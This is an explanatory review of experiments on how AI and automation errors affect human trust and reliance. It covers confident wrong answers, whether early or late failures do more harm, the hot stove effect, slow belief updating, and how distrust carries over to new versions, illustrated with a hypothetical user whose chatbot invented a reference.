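Other studies also found that failures look worse when the task is easy. Anthis and colleagues cite an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people rated a predictive model as less accurate when its errors fell on tasks described as easy rather than difficult or impossible. In the railway study, the AI lost about 12 points more for missing someone who was easy to see than for missing someone who wasn't, which is much less than the 30 points it lost for any miss.

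Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern in participants' bids but didn't find it. Half the participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, and half saw it fail on the most complex. Their average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one, because the margin of error allows for a real penalty of about three cents, roughly the amount by which two extra errors lowered bids.

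Failures on easy tasks may change what people think of an AI but not what they do with it, which would reconcile the studies. Anthis and colleagues found some support for this, since failures on simple diagrams significantly lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is to them. But the parents who saw Dewey's strange mistakes also changed their behaviour.

Anthis and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that people mind strange errors less when they can see the pattern. Calculators are nothing like people, but people don't avoid them for that reason. In the diagram experiment, all the errors fell at one end of the difficulty scale, and participants saw the tasks roughly in order, so they could work out where the tool was weak. The parents saw two baffling answers and couldn't predict which question would produce another. The diagrams also differed only in complexity, from three boxes to seven,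 and failing to draw three boxes may not seem as absurd as answering a question about car seats by talking about baby food.

On this account, Joan would have minded the invented article less if she had known that chatbots of the time often made up references but translated well. She could have used them for translation without relying on them for references.

### Wrong answers given with confidence

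The AI also presented the invented article with no sign of doubt. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an error damages trust more when the AI is confident. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, then learned the truth and won or lost the money. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

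On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right than when it was wrong. A wrong answer with low confidence didn't hurt the player, because she could bet that it was wrong and win. One group saw only normal questions. Another saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers in a row with confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more normal questions.

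The first group later bet an average of 7 cents and the second 5 cents. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One such answer lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, and more than five lowered them no further. So it took about three such errors to produce a reliable loss of trust, and a study of this size can't show much about the effect of just one.

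Trust then barely recovered. Over the last twenty questions, people who had seen five confidently wrong answers were still betting 5.3 cents, against 6.8 cents in the group that had seen none. By then they could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the others (90% against 92%), but they earned less because they bet less. This is clear under-reliance, though on a small scale. The average session lasted less than seven minutes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over weeks.

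The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of confidence from the effect of error, because no group saw five wrong answers in a row with low confidence. Five errors in a row might have lowered bets whatever the AI's confidence was. But another group saw five right answers with very low confidence and also bet less afterwards, though the effect was smaller. Since the AI had made no errors in that stretch, misleading confidence must lower bets somewhat by itself.

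Confident errors in one subject also made people rely less on the AI in another. When the researchers mixed maths with trivia and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of them, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that type of question and by 0.5 cents on the other, where the AI had done nothing unusual.

This result is older and comes from a simulated system that displayed a percentage, which chatbots rarely do. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) found some support for it in a task with a machine-learning classifier. Performance mattered most, but when it dropped, people trusted a model more if its stated confidence was accurate.

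The experiments by Jones and colleagues used real chatbots. They didn't vary how confident the adviser sounded, but Experiment 3 made a similar comparison between participants who heard the adviser argue its case in a conversation and participants who got only a message stating its answer. Without feedback, 48% of those who had the conversation switched to the answer of an adviser that had never been right, compared with 16% of those who got only the message. People are therefore more likely to accept a wrong answer when a chatbot defends it well. If the 2023 result also holds for chatbots, confidence makes an error harder to discover and more damaging once someone discovers it.

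### What "salient" can mean

Researchers can measure both parts of salience, noticing and remembering. They can ask users after each answer whether it was right, which gives the share of errors users notice, and ask a month later which errors they remember. To measure how noticing errors affects reliance, they can reveal the right answers to a random half of users and then compare how much the two halves rely on the system, as Jones and colleagues did.

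People in those experiments also stopped trusting the adviser when they learned for certain that an answer was wrong, but not when they only doubted it. Joan found out for herself that the answer she got was wrong when she went looking for the article.

The average damage an error does to trust is the chance that the user notices it multiplied by how much trust she loses if she does. Suppose an invented reference has an 80% chance of being discovered and would lower the accuracy Joan expects by 20 points, so the average loss is 16 points. Suppose the chatbot also gives her a wrong date that forces her to reprint a book. Tracing that error to the chatbot would lower her expectation by 40 points, but there is only a 5% chance that she will, so the average loss is 2 points. On average, the invented reference does eight times as much damage to her trust as the wrong date, even though it wasted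 only an afternoon.

These numbers are invented, and the severity of an error does matter once people know about it. Šabanović, Kapadia and colleagues (2025) had 364 people evaluate a classifier that made mistakes in military security or social media moderation, and found that trust depended on the classifier's accuracy and on the severity and timing of its errors. But those participants were there to look for mistakes. Outside the laboratory, Joan may not learn of a serious error until a reader writes to her two years later, when she no longer remembers where she got the date.

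The errors that users hold against a chatbot are therefore a skewed sample of the errors it makes. Users notice invented references and miscounted letters because anyone can check them, but they may never notice a plausible mistake about the law of canal tolls. If a new model stopped inventing references but remained as unreliable about tolls, Joan could discover the improvement in an afternoon and might not find the remaining fault for years.

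## Does an early failure do more harm than a late one?

Researchers can test whether an early failure does more harm than a late one by giving people the same successes and failures in different orders. The effect is called primacy if people who see the failures first end up with less trust, and recency if those who see them last do, because they have given the latest evidence too much weight. Some experiments have found primacy, some have found recency, and one found no difference.

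### Early errors and what people do next

The clearest evidence that early failures do more harm comes from *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023). In two laboratory experiments, people used a predictive algorithm that made a substantial error either when they first started using it or after extended use. The early error caused a large, lasting drop in their reliance on the algorithm, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary one.

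In a commentary for the Kelley School of Business, the researchers write that trust after an early error "never fully recovered to the level of no error". People who had already seen enough successes treated a late error as a fluke.

An error should leave trust slightly lower whenever it comes, so having less trust than the no-error group isn't in itself a bias. The important comparison is between the two groups that saw an error. Trust recovered in the late-error group, which presumably had fewer rounds left to recover, but stayed low in the early-error group.

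Kim and colleagues apply their finding to Google, whose chatbot Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in its first advertisement in February 2023. Google's parent company lost $100 billion of market value in a day. This is weak support for the finding, because the investors who sold were judging Google's prospects rather than deciding whether to follow Bard's advice.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, found that an early error reduced people's reliance on an AI, but only temporarily. They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing the AI's advice. People reported less trust after an error whether it came early or late, but they followed the advice significantly less only after an early error. Trust recovered quickly in both groups, and reliance recovered too.

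An unbiased user would also react more to the early error and then recover, so these results support Kim and colleagues on the immediate damage but not on the lasting damage. They also don't quite establish that the early error did more immediate damage than the late one. If reliance fell by 10 points after the early error and 7 after the late one, the first fall could be statistically significant and the second not, even though the gap between them was small enough to be chance.

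### Users who can spot the errors

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether first impressions depend on how much the user knows about the subject. Participants saw 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. A simulated AI named the animal in each photograph and highlighted the parts of the picture that supposedly led to that name. It named 19 animals correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and the others saw all the incorrect ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

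Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures. Entomologists who saw the incorrect names first gave clearly lower ratings on average than those who saw the correct names first. The order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the AI too much either way.

Much of that gap could appear without any bias, even if participants simply reported the share of correct names so far each time the researchers asked. A participant who saw the correct names first would report 100% for the first three ratings and then gradually fall to 47.5%. One who saw the incorrect names first would report 0% for the first four ratings and then rise to 47.5%. Their ratings would average 80% and 17%, although both would finish at the same rating.

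Better evidence comes from the end of the task, when everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. Nourani and colleagues asked participants to estimate the AI's overall accuracy, and the entomologists who saw the correct names first gave higher estimates than those who saw the incorrect ones first. An unbiased person would have given the same estimate after seeing the pictures in either order.

The entomologists' comments also suggest that those who saw the AI's errors first were slow to change their minds. Of the 28 who saw the correct names first, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen as the errors appeared. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only 8 wrote that their trust had risen, although the AI was right about all of the last 19 pictures. Another 11 said they had distrusted it throughout, and 5 said their trust had fallen. One noticed that the AI "got much better towards the end" but already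 distrusted it by then.

A standard trust questionnaire at the same point gave a weaker result. Across all participants, the effect of order just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices showed no first-impression effect because they couldn't identify the errors, so they might have reacted as the entomologists did if they could. This fits the experiments in which people kept relying on a bad adviser until someone told them it was wrong. It also means that the same user can form a bad first impression on one subject and not on another. Joan knows enough about canals to check a reference, but if the chatbot had begun by mistranslating her Dutch letters, she might have kept trusting it.

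The entomologists had much better reason for distrust than Joan did. Their AI began with 21 errors in a row and was wrong more often than right over the whole task. A usually good system that fails once at the start might leave a much weaker impression.

An earlier experiment by Nourani and others used an AI that recognised what was happening in videos. People who saw its strengths first formed a better impression of it, while those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves, according to *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025).

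### A bad first session, then two good ones

Most of these experiments last less than half an hour, but Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions in one week, two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for a home that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent and a nearby supermarket. Only one of the 12 homes on the website met them all, and finding it earned a bonus of £0.25. Participants could look through the homes themselves or press a button for a recommendation.

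In each session, the recommendations were either all correct or all wrong. That makes eight possible orders over three sessions, and the researchers assigned about 25 people to each. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire at the end of every session.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, mainly from the results of people who had one good session and two bad ones. Those who had the good session first gave higher trust scores, averaged over the week, than those who had it last. But this is the same kind of average as in the insect study. Even a person who kept an accurate tally would give a higher average if the good session came first, because they would score the system at 100%, 50% and 33%, compared with 0%, 0% and 33% if it came last.

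Among people with two good sessions and one bad one, the order made no significant difference to average trust. Here too, if people had rated the system by its share of good sessions so far, their ratings would have averaged 89% when the bad session came last and 39% when it came first. The lack of a gap suggests that people based their ratings largely on the session they had just finished. Those who started with a bad session trusted the system more after the second session and more again after the third, which gives little support to the idea that a bad start is hard to undo.

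People's behavior only partly matched that recovery. After a bad first session and a good second one, they asked for a recommendation in about 67% of searches in the third session, up from 52% in the first. But they were still cautious about using the recommendations. When they looked at a correct one in the third session, they submitted it about 63% of the time, compared with about 82% for people whose sessions had gone good, bad, good.

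Both groups had seen one good session and one bad one before the third session, and the group that followed the advice more had seen the bad one more recently. The difference could come from a first impression that lasted four days and still affected behaviour after the ratings had recovered. It could also be chance, because each group had fewer than twenty people.

About a fifth of the people who started the study didn't finish it. If those whom the system had failed were more likely to drop out, the study would make trust look easier to recover than it is. The researchers also left out of the trust analysis 26 people who never asked for a recommendation. That was sensible, since they had no experience of the system to rate, but people who won't try a system are the kind of people this research is meant to explain.

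### When the last failure does more harm

Studies of robots have found the opposite order effect. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected their trust and how often they switched modes. According to a later summary, people were slightly more likely to take control when the drop came in the middle or late in the run than at the start, but the difference could have been due to chance.

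That summary comes from Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, who ran a more controlled test in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*. They showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The arm brought all the required parts in two videos, some in two and none in two. One group saw the failures first, another saw them in the middle and a third saw them last. Everyone then played a short memory game, so that they would have to recall the robot's work, before rating the robot on several scales.

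On a scale of 1 to 7, average trust was 2.59 when the failures came last, 3.65 when they came in the middle and 3.68 when they came first. Ratings of competence followed the same pattern. Early failures did no more harm than middle ones, so the experiment shows a recency effect but no sign of a primacy effect.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker recency effect in the 364-person experiment mentioned earlier. Participants played military operators or social media moderators while an AI sorted 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one in between, and the rest saw no errors. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

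Trust averaged only slightly higher when the error came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). A late error substantially reduced trust only when it was severe. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one. The differences were significant only in the military setting, where people were less trusting after a severe last error than after a mild first or last error, or no error at all. The reported significant differences don't include the comparison that would best show recency, between a severe error on the first image and a severe error on the last.

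Participants explained why an early error could matter less. One person in the social media group said that after a mistake on the first image, the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". In the military groups, however, people who had seen a severe error at the start more often stayed wary. One said that thirteen correct answers didn't change the fact that the system could make a substantial mistake.

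### Does it depend on when researchers ask?

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, offer a way to reconcile these results. Researchers have traditionally measured trust with a questionnaire after a run, when the latest events are fresh in people's minds. Desai and colleagues also asked people about their trust at intervals during the run. They found that an early drop in the robot's reliability caused a loss of trust that didn't show up in the later questionnaire. If this holds generally, late failures look worse when trust is measured at the end, and early failures look worse when it is measured throughout.

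The results above fit this fairly well. Two studies, one by Luebbers and colleagues and one by Freel and colleagues, questioned participants at the end and found a recency effect. Kim and colleagues tracked reliance over repeated use and found a primacy effect. In the insect study, order clearly affected ratings during the task, but its effect on the final questionnaire was uncertain.

But this explanation partly weakens the claim it is meant to defend. A questionnaire at the end of a run might not show an early loss of trust because it is too crude to detect the loss, or because the person's trust has come back. Only a lasting loss can help explain why someone avoids chatbots for three years.

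Measuring trust throughout a session also introduces a bias, as the arithmetic for the insect and housing studies shows. Researchers collect many ratings while trust is low or recovering from an early failure, but only a few between a late failure and the end of the session. Adding up or averaging the ratings therefore makes the early failure look worse, even if both failures lower trust by the same amount for the same length of time.

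Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) make this criticism of earlier research in *How Can I Trust You?* and tried to avoid the problem in their own study. Their 40 participants sat in a driving simulator and watched YouTube videos while an automated system drove along a motorway. On the last of three drives of about 15 minutes each, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. This failure came near the start of the drive for half the participants and near the end for the other half. The researchers asked each participant aloud eight times to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7, and compared the last rating before the failure with the first one after it.

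Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. Ebinger and colleagues had expected the early failure to do more harm, but the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and could easily be due to chance. With only 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Within the margin of error, an early failure could have reduced trust by up to about 12 percentage points more than a late one, or up to about 19 points less.

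Drivers who experienced the early failure regained their trust by the end of the drive. They looked at the road more when the car swerved but soon went back to their videos, while their trust ratings were still rising.

This is good evidence that the timing of a failure within a drive makes no great difference to the immediate loss of trust, but it is weaker evidence about first impressions. The "early" failure came after a practice drive and two full drives, so participants already had over half an hour's experience of automated driving. The researchers tried to address this by telling them that each drive used a different version of the system, but that works only if people start afresh with a new version.

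The timing of the questions can't explain all the results. The entomologists estimated accuracy at the end of the task, and their estimates still showed primacy. We also can't tell from the robot videos whether asking throughout would have given a different answer. Luebbers and colleagues collected ratings between videos, but they asked only about the robot's competence in the video people had just watched. The average rating was about the same in all three orders. Every group watched the same six videos, so the averages should have matched even if the order affected people's overall trust.

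### Severity, control and the length of the session

Severe errors can make timing matter more, but studies differ on whether early or late ones do more harm. In the military groups, a severe error did the most harm at the end. Freel and colleagues cite research by Rossi and others on a companion robot, in which severe errors did more harm at the beginning than at the end. Severity alone therefore can't explain the difference.

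How much control users have may matter more than when an error occurs. Kim and colleagues found that the timing of an error no longer had a significant effect when people were given more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. This is similar to the earlier finding that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it slightly. A person who can discount a doubtful prediction has less reason to abandon the algorithm after one bad result.

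Chatbot users have a great deal of control. They choose what to ask, keep the sentences they like and can look up anything that matters. If control removes the effect of timing, an early failure may be no worse than a late one for most chatbot users. That would seriously challenge the usual account of first impressions, although an effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Some users may also not realize how much control they have. After a chatbot invents an article, a new user might not think to ask it only for things she can check.

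The studies that found a recency effect gave participants neither control nor anything to decide. Participants watched a robot or a classifier at work and then said what they thought of it. In the studies by Kim and colleagues and Kahr and colleagues, people had to decide how far to follow advice. So the disagreement may stem as much from measuring trust in some studies and reliance in others as from when researchers asked. A late failure can leave someone with a low opinion of a system she keeps using, as it did with the legal cases.

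Short sessions probably exaggerate the recency effect. When Freel and colleagues put an error on the last of 14 images, participants rated the classifier before they could see it do better. Kim and colleagues found that the effect of a late error fades with further use. A questionnaire a month later might therefore show a much smaller recency effect, because the last image would no longer be the participants' most recent memory of AI.

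Short sessions could also hide any extra harm from an early failure. "Late" in these experiments means after a few minutes or a few dozen tries, while a regular chatbot user may have had hundreds of good answers before a bad one. If a long record of success protects trust, these experiments measured very little of that protection. They also kept showing people the system after it failed, whereas Joan could close the window and never see another answer.

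The best evidence on lasting harm comes from studies that continued after the error. Kim and colleagues found a persistent loss of reliance, and the entomologists' estimates suggest a persistent loss of confidence after a very bad start. But trust recovered in the legal cases, in the driving simulator and over the week of house-hunting. An early failure probably reduces reliance more at first than a late one does, at least when users have little control. It is much less certain that the difference lasts even to the end of an experiment.

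| Study | When the errors came | What researchers measured, and when | Which did more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | At first use or after extended use | Reliance, over repeated use | Early, but no significant difference when users had more control |
| Kahr and colleagues | Early or late in 14 legal cases | Trust and reliance, over the series of cases | Early for reliance; trust fell after both; both measures recovered |
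| Nourani and colleagues | First 21 or last 21 of 40 pictures | Trust, every five pictures | Early for entomologists; no difference for novices |
| Nourani and colleagues | Same | Estimated accuracy and a trust questionnaire, at the end | Early for entomologists' estimates; not significant on the questionnaire |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | In whole sessions, over a week | Trust, after each session | Early when two of three sessions were bad; no difference when one was |
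| Desai and colleagues, 2012 | At different points in a robot run | Switching to manual control, during the run | Middle or late, but possibly chance |
| Desai and colleagues, 2013 | At different points in a robot run | Trust, during and after the run | Early loss visible during the run and hidden afterwards |
| Luebbers and colleagues | First, middle or last two of six videos | Trust and competence, at the end | Late |
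| Freel and colleagues | First, last or random image of 14 | Trust, at the end | Late, if severe and in a military setting |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Near the start or end of a drive | Trust, just before and after the failure | No difference |

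## Why could distrust outlast the fault that caused it?

A user who gives up on a chatbot after a failure may distrust it for years because she no longer sees the evidence that would change her mind. This can happen even if she isn't stubborn and reasons correctly.

### Quitting hides the evidence

Joan's tally of imagined successes and failures defines a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely she thinks each possible accuracy is. Its mean is the accuracy she expects. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that a model built on this distribution predicts people's moment-to-moment trust in automation better than earlier models.

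Suppose Joan again starts with 4 successes and 1 failure, written (4, 1), so she expects the chatbot to be right 80% of the time. A good answer saves her 30 minutes and a bad one wastes 70, so she uses the chatbot only while that figure is at least 70%. If the very first answer is the invented article, her tally becomes (4, 2), or 67%, and she quits. If ten good answers come first, the same failure leaves her at (14, 2), or 87.5%, and she keeps using it.

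Joan would also have reached (14, 2) if the same eleven answers had come in the other order, with the bad one first. But if she quits after that bad answer, she never sees the ten good ones. An experimenter who compared her a year later with the Joan who saw the good answers first would find what looks like a first-impression bias, even though neither had given any answer too much weight.

Now suppose many people start with Joan's tally and her threshold, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time. About one in seven will eventually quit, and roughly seven in ten of those will quit because the first answer was wrong. They all leave believing the chatbot is right less than 70% of the time, and nothing afterwards corrects them. Overestimates don't last. Someone who gets five right answers in a row by luck from a chatbot that is right only 60% of the time will expect 90% accuracy, so she will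 keep using it and learn that it is less accurate.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. This kind of learning can by itself produce the caution that people often attribute to a dislike of risk or change. The bias shrinks when people learn more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory, but they also stick for longer with options that really are bad.

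With chatbots, the stove also cools down while the cat is away, so Joan's estimate of 67% becomes less accurate with every improvement.

Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when a bad impression only makes people use something less, rather than quit. Suppose that after the failure Joan asks two questions in the next month instead of ten, and every answer is right. Her estimate ends the month at 75% instead of 87.5%. Denrell also showed that most learners who follow Bayes' rule end up underestimating an option. Their estimates can still be right on average, if a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates.

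By her own figures, Joan gave up too soon. When she put the chance of a good answer at 67%, one more question would have lost her about three minutes on average. But a good answer would have raised her estimate to 71%, high enough for each later question to save her about a minute and a half. One more try was therefore worthwhile if she had at least four more questions to ask afterwards.

A more patient user would make this mistake less often, but she would still give up after a long enough run of bad luck. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter that reviews this research, explains that even a rational algorithm can have the same bias.

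### What people learn when they can refuse to try

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) used a computer game called BeanFest to test how avoidance affects learning. Players saw 36 beans, which differed in shape and number of speckles, and chose whether to eat each one. A good bean gave them 10 units of energy and a bad one took away 10. They learned what a bean was worth only if they ate it.

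After three rounds, 88 students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. To test whether this was because bad experiences are more memorable, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students and told half of them the value of every bean, including the ones they had turned down. The gap disappeared in that half, but students who learned only from the beans they accepted still recognised bad ones better.

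Two more experiments changed how willing people were to take risks. In one, good beans earned 10 points and bad ones lost 2, or good beans earned 2 and bad ones lost 10. Players tried 73% of the beans when the penalty was small and 63% when it was large, and the gap between good and bad beans was smaller for those who tried more. By the same logic, Joan might go back to a chatbot for an answer she can check in a minute long before she trusts it with a footnote.

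The last experiment studied false reputations. Before the game, 75 students read notes, supposedly from earlier players, that called round beans with few speckles either good or bad. Some of the notes were wrong. By the fourth such bean, players falsely told the beans were good avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Most players falsely told the beans were bad were still avoiding them after 15 chances to try one. Only this group judged these beans inaccurately at the end.

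So distrust can spread to people who never experienced the fault. When Joan tells her friends that these programs make things up, a friend who believes her may never try one. The friend does have to believe her, since a milder hint in a preliminary experiment had no overall effect. Avoidance also wasn't the only cause of distrust, because some players called the beans bad at the end because of the note, whatever they had experienced during the game.

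Playing a game with beans is very different from avoiding a chatbot for three years, but Denrell's paper cites evidence from more realistic settings. Some researchers have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and others have used field data to show that it can account for executives' attitudes to risk. The effect also occurs in online reviews. If bad reviews put shoppers off a product, few will buy it and write better ones.

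If anything, the problem is worse for Joan than for the BeanFest players. The game kept offering them the beans they had rejected, so they could try one again just by pressing a different key. Joan has to decide to open a chatbot again, and perhaps set up an account.

### When one failure counts for several successes

So far, the tally has counted each answer equally. Yang and colleagues measured how much people's trust changes after a success and after a failure. After seeing a series of pictures, 75 people completed 40 trials of a memory test, each time choosing which of two pictures they had seen before. An automated aid recommended an answer and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After each trial, participants learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

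Trust fell by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct one, a ratio of about three to one. If Joan counts one failure as three, her tally after the invented article is (4, 4), or 50%. She would then need six good answers in a row to get back to 70%, so one more try out of curiosity would no longer bring her back. With equal counting, one good answer would have been enough.

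If people count each failure three times, their trust could also stay low even when they use the system all the time. In the long run, Joan would rate a chatbot that is right 80% of the time at only 57%. It would have to be right at least 87.5% of the time for her to keep using it.

But a person who counts successes and failures equally and expects 75% accuracy also reacts three times as strongly to a failure as to a success, because the failure is more surprising. If her tally is six successes and two failures, another failure lowers her expectation by about 8 percentage points, while another success raises it by about 3. The ratio therefore doesn't show that people count failures triple.

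The trust ratings after the last trial are a better test. Someone who started with Joan's tally and counted every answer equally would end at 71%, 80% or 89%, depending on how reliable the aid was. If she counted failures triple, she would end at 46%, 59% or 75%. Participants' trust averaged 57, 74 and 82, about what we would expect if a failure counted as much as one and a half to two successes. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers asked about trust, not accuracy.

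An answer's effect on trust also depended on whether the participant could answer correctly alone. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when she had first chosen the wrong picture and then took the advice, but by only 1.2 when she had been right from the start. Joan already knows the answers to many questions about canals, so a chatbot that gets them right may do little to restore her trust. A novice would gain more trust from the same answers, but only if she found out that they were right.

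People were also more forgiving of errors that did no harm. When a participant had first chosen the right picture, a wrong recommendation lowered her trust in the aid by 5.0 points if she switched to the recommended picture and by 3.7 if she kept her own answer. Joan caught the invented article before it reached a footnote, and might have been angrier if a reviewer had caught it instead.

### Beliefs that hardly move

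People may also distrust an improved system because they are slow to revise their beliefs in general. Biswas and colleagues found that participants updated their beliefs at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Avoidance can't explain this, because after each of the 7,200 trials the participant saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, even when they had chosen to work alone.

Slow updating would have protected Joan at first. If she had lowered her expectation by only half as much as the tally prescribes, it would have been 73% after the first failure, and she would have kept using the chatbot. Denrell and March found that slow learning offers this protection. But if something had already brought her tally to (4, 4), an expectation of 50%, slow updating would delay her recovery. Moving half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, she would need 32 good answers in a row to get back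 to 70%, rather than six.

The figure of one half is an average. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that people's stated belief did not change at all after 67.3% of trials. When it did change, it moved 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The paper warns against concluding that people are nearly perfect learners some of the time, because the 95% figure leaves out every case in which the evidence had no visible effect.

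Some participants gave the same estimate of the AI's accuracy throughout a task or the whole experiment. Those who never changed their estimate in 30 trials began and ended a task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. The others began equally far off but finished 21 points away. The participants who never changed their estimate had seen equally surprising results, so they also had reason to change it.

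When someone gives the same answer after a new result, her belief may not have changed, or it may have changed too little for her to report. Someone whose confidence drops from 80% to 77% may not bother to move the slider, and after twenty trials she may be bored. People were more likely to change their answer when a result was further from what they expected, which fits either explanation. They also changed it slightly more often in the first three trials of a task (36% to 37% of the time) than later (about 29% to 33%). That is weak support for the idea that early evidence matters more, since people have most to learn at the start.

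The reanalysis matters for Joan because an average can hide the people who quit. Suppose that after the first failure a third of users lower their expectation by the full 13 points and the rest don't change it. The average falls only from 80% to about 76%, still well above the threshold. But a third of users are now at 67%, below the threshold, so they leave. A company that looked only at average trust would conclude that the failure had done little harm.

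### What a new version inherits

Biswas and colleagues also measured carry-over, or how much of their belief about one task people transfer to the next. Their AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on the image questions, and participants did the three tasks in random order. For every 10 points higher people's belief was at the end of one task, their expectation at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

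The paper treats any carry-over between tasks as a bias because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same AI did all three, and someone who has watched it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. Part of the link may also arise because trusting people give high ratings throughout. The estimate was 4.3 points in a simple analysis and 3.0 in one that allowed for such differences.

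If beliefs carry over in the same way between versions, we can work out what happens when Joan hears about a new model. Suppose that 35% of her expectation comes from her experience of the old version and 65% from the 80% she would expect of a chatbot she knew nothing about. If she counted the old failure triple and left at 50%, she now expects:

0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 80% = 69.5%

She is half a point below her threshold, so she doesn't try the new version, no matter how good it is. This is only an illustration, since the experiment changed the task and kept the AI the same. The result is also fragile. She would expect 71% with 30% carry-over, or 72% if she had counted the failure double instead of triple, and in either case she would try the new version.

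This amount of carry-over also wouldn't keep her away for long. If she skips the new version, 35% of her 69.5% expectation carries over to the one after that, and she expects 76% from it. Her distrust fades with each release even if she tries none of them. She would stay away through many versions only if she carried over much more of her old belief or didn't notice that the model had changed.

A bad impression might carry over to new things more than a good one does. In BeanFest, Fazio and colleagues also showed players beans that had never appeared in the game. Players called these bad more often than good, even if they had learned the value of every bean in the game. A new bean had to look more like a good bean to be called good than it had to look like a bad bean to be called bad. If people judge chatbots this way, a new model that looks like the old one starts at a disadvantage, even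 among people who know the old one's whole record.

### Telling the explanations apart

Any of these mechanisms can leave someone with too little trust in an improved system, but what happens if she keeps using it should depend on which one caused the distrust.

| What keeps trust low | If the user has to keep using the improved system | If she is free to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Trust recovers as fast as the evidence warrants | Trust stays where it was when she left |
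| Extra weight on failures | Trust recovers partly, but settles below the system's true accuracy | She leaves sooner, and one good answer may not bring her back |
| Slow updating | Trust recovers slowly, as it would have fallen slowly | She is less likely to leave after one failure |
| Carry-over | Trust starts low on a new task or version, then follows the new evidence | She may never try the new version |

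Researchers could separate these two explanations by adapting the second BeanFest experiment. They could make a chatbot fail early, improve it, and then let everyone choose whether to keep using it. They would show a random half of the people who leave what the chatbot would have answered to each later question, and whether it was right. If only the people who weren't shown the answers still distrust it a month later, avoidance is the cause. If both groups still distrust it, the belief itself is hard to change.

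Experiments suggest that distrust can last both because of how users weigh answers and because they avoid the system. In the betting game with confidently wrong answers, players saw every later answer and still bet less than others at the end, so avoidance can't have been the reason. In the driving simulator and the legal cases, participants also had to continue, and their trust recovered. Over several years, though, avoidance probably matters most. Good answers can still raise trust among users who update slowly or give failures extra weight, but users who have left don't see those answers.

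Simply comparing people who ignore an AI after a failure with people who don't can be misleading, as *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows. Participants gave an estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise, without being told who was right. The researchers picked out cases in which the AI contradicted someone who was almost certain and who then hardly moved, as if she thought it had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, people revised their estimate only 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But after the researchers allowed for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the gap fell to less than one percentage point and could have been chance. Most of the apparent reaction came from people and situations in which revisions were rare anyway.

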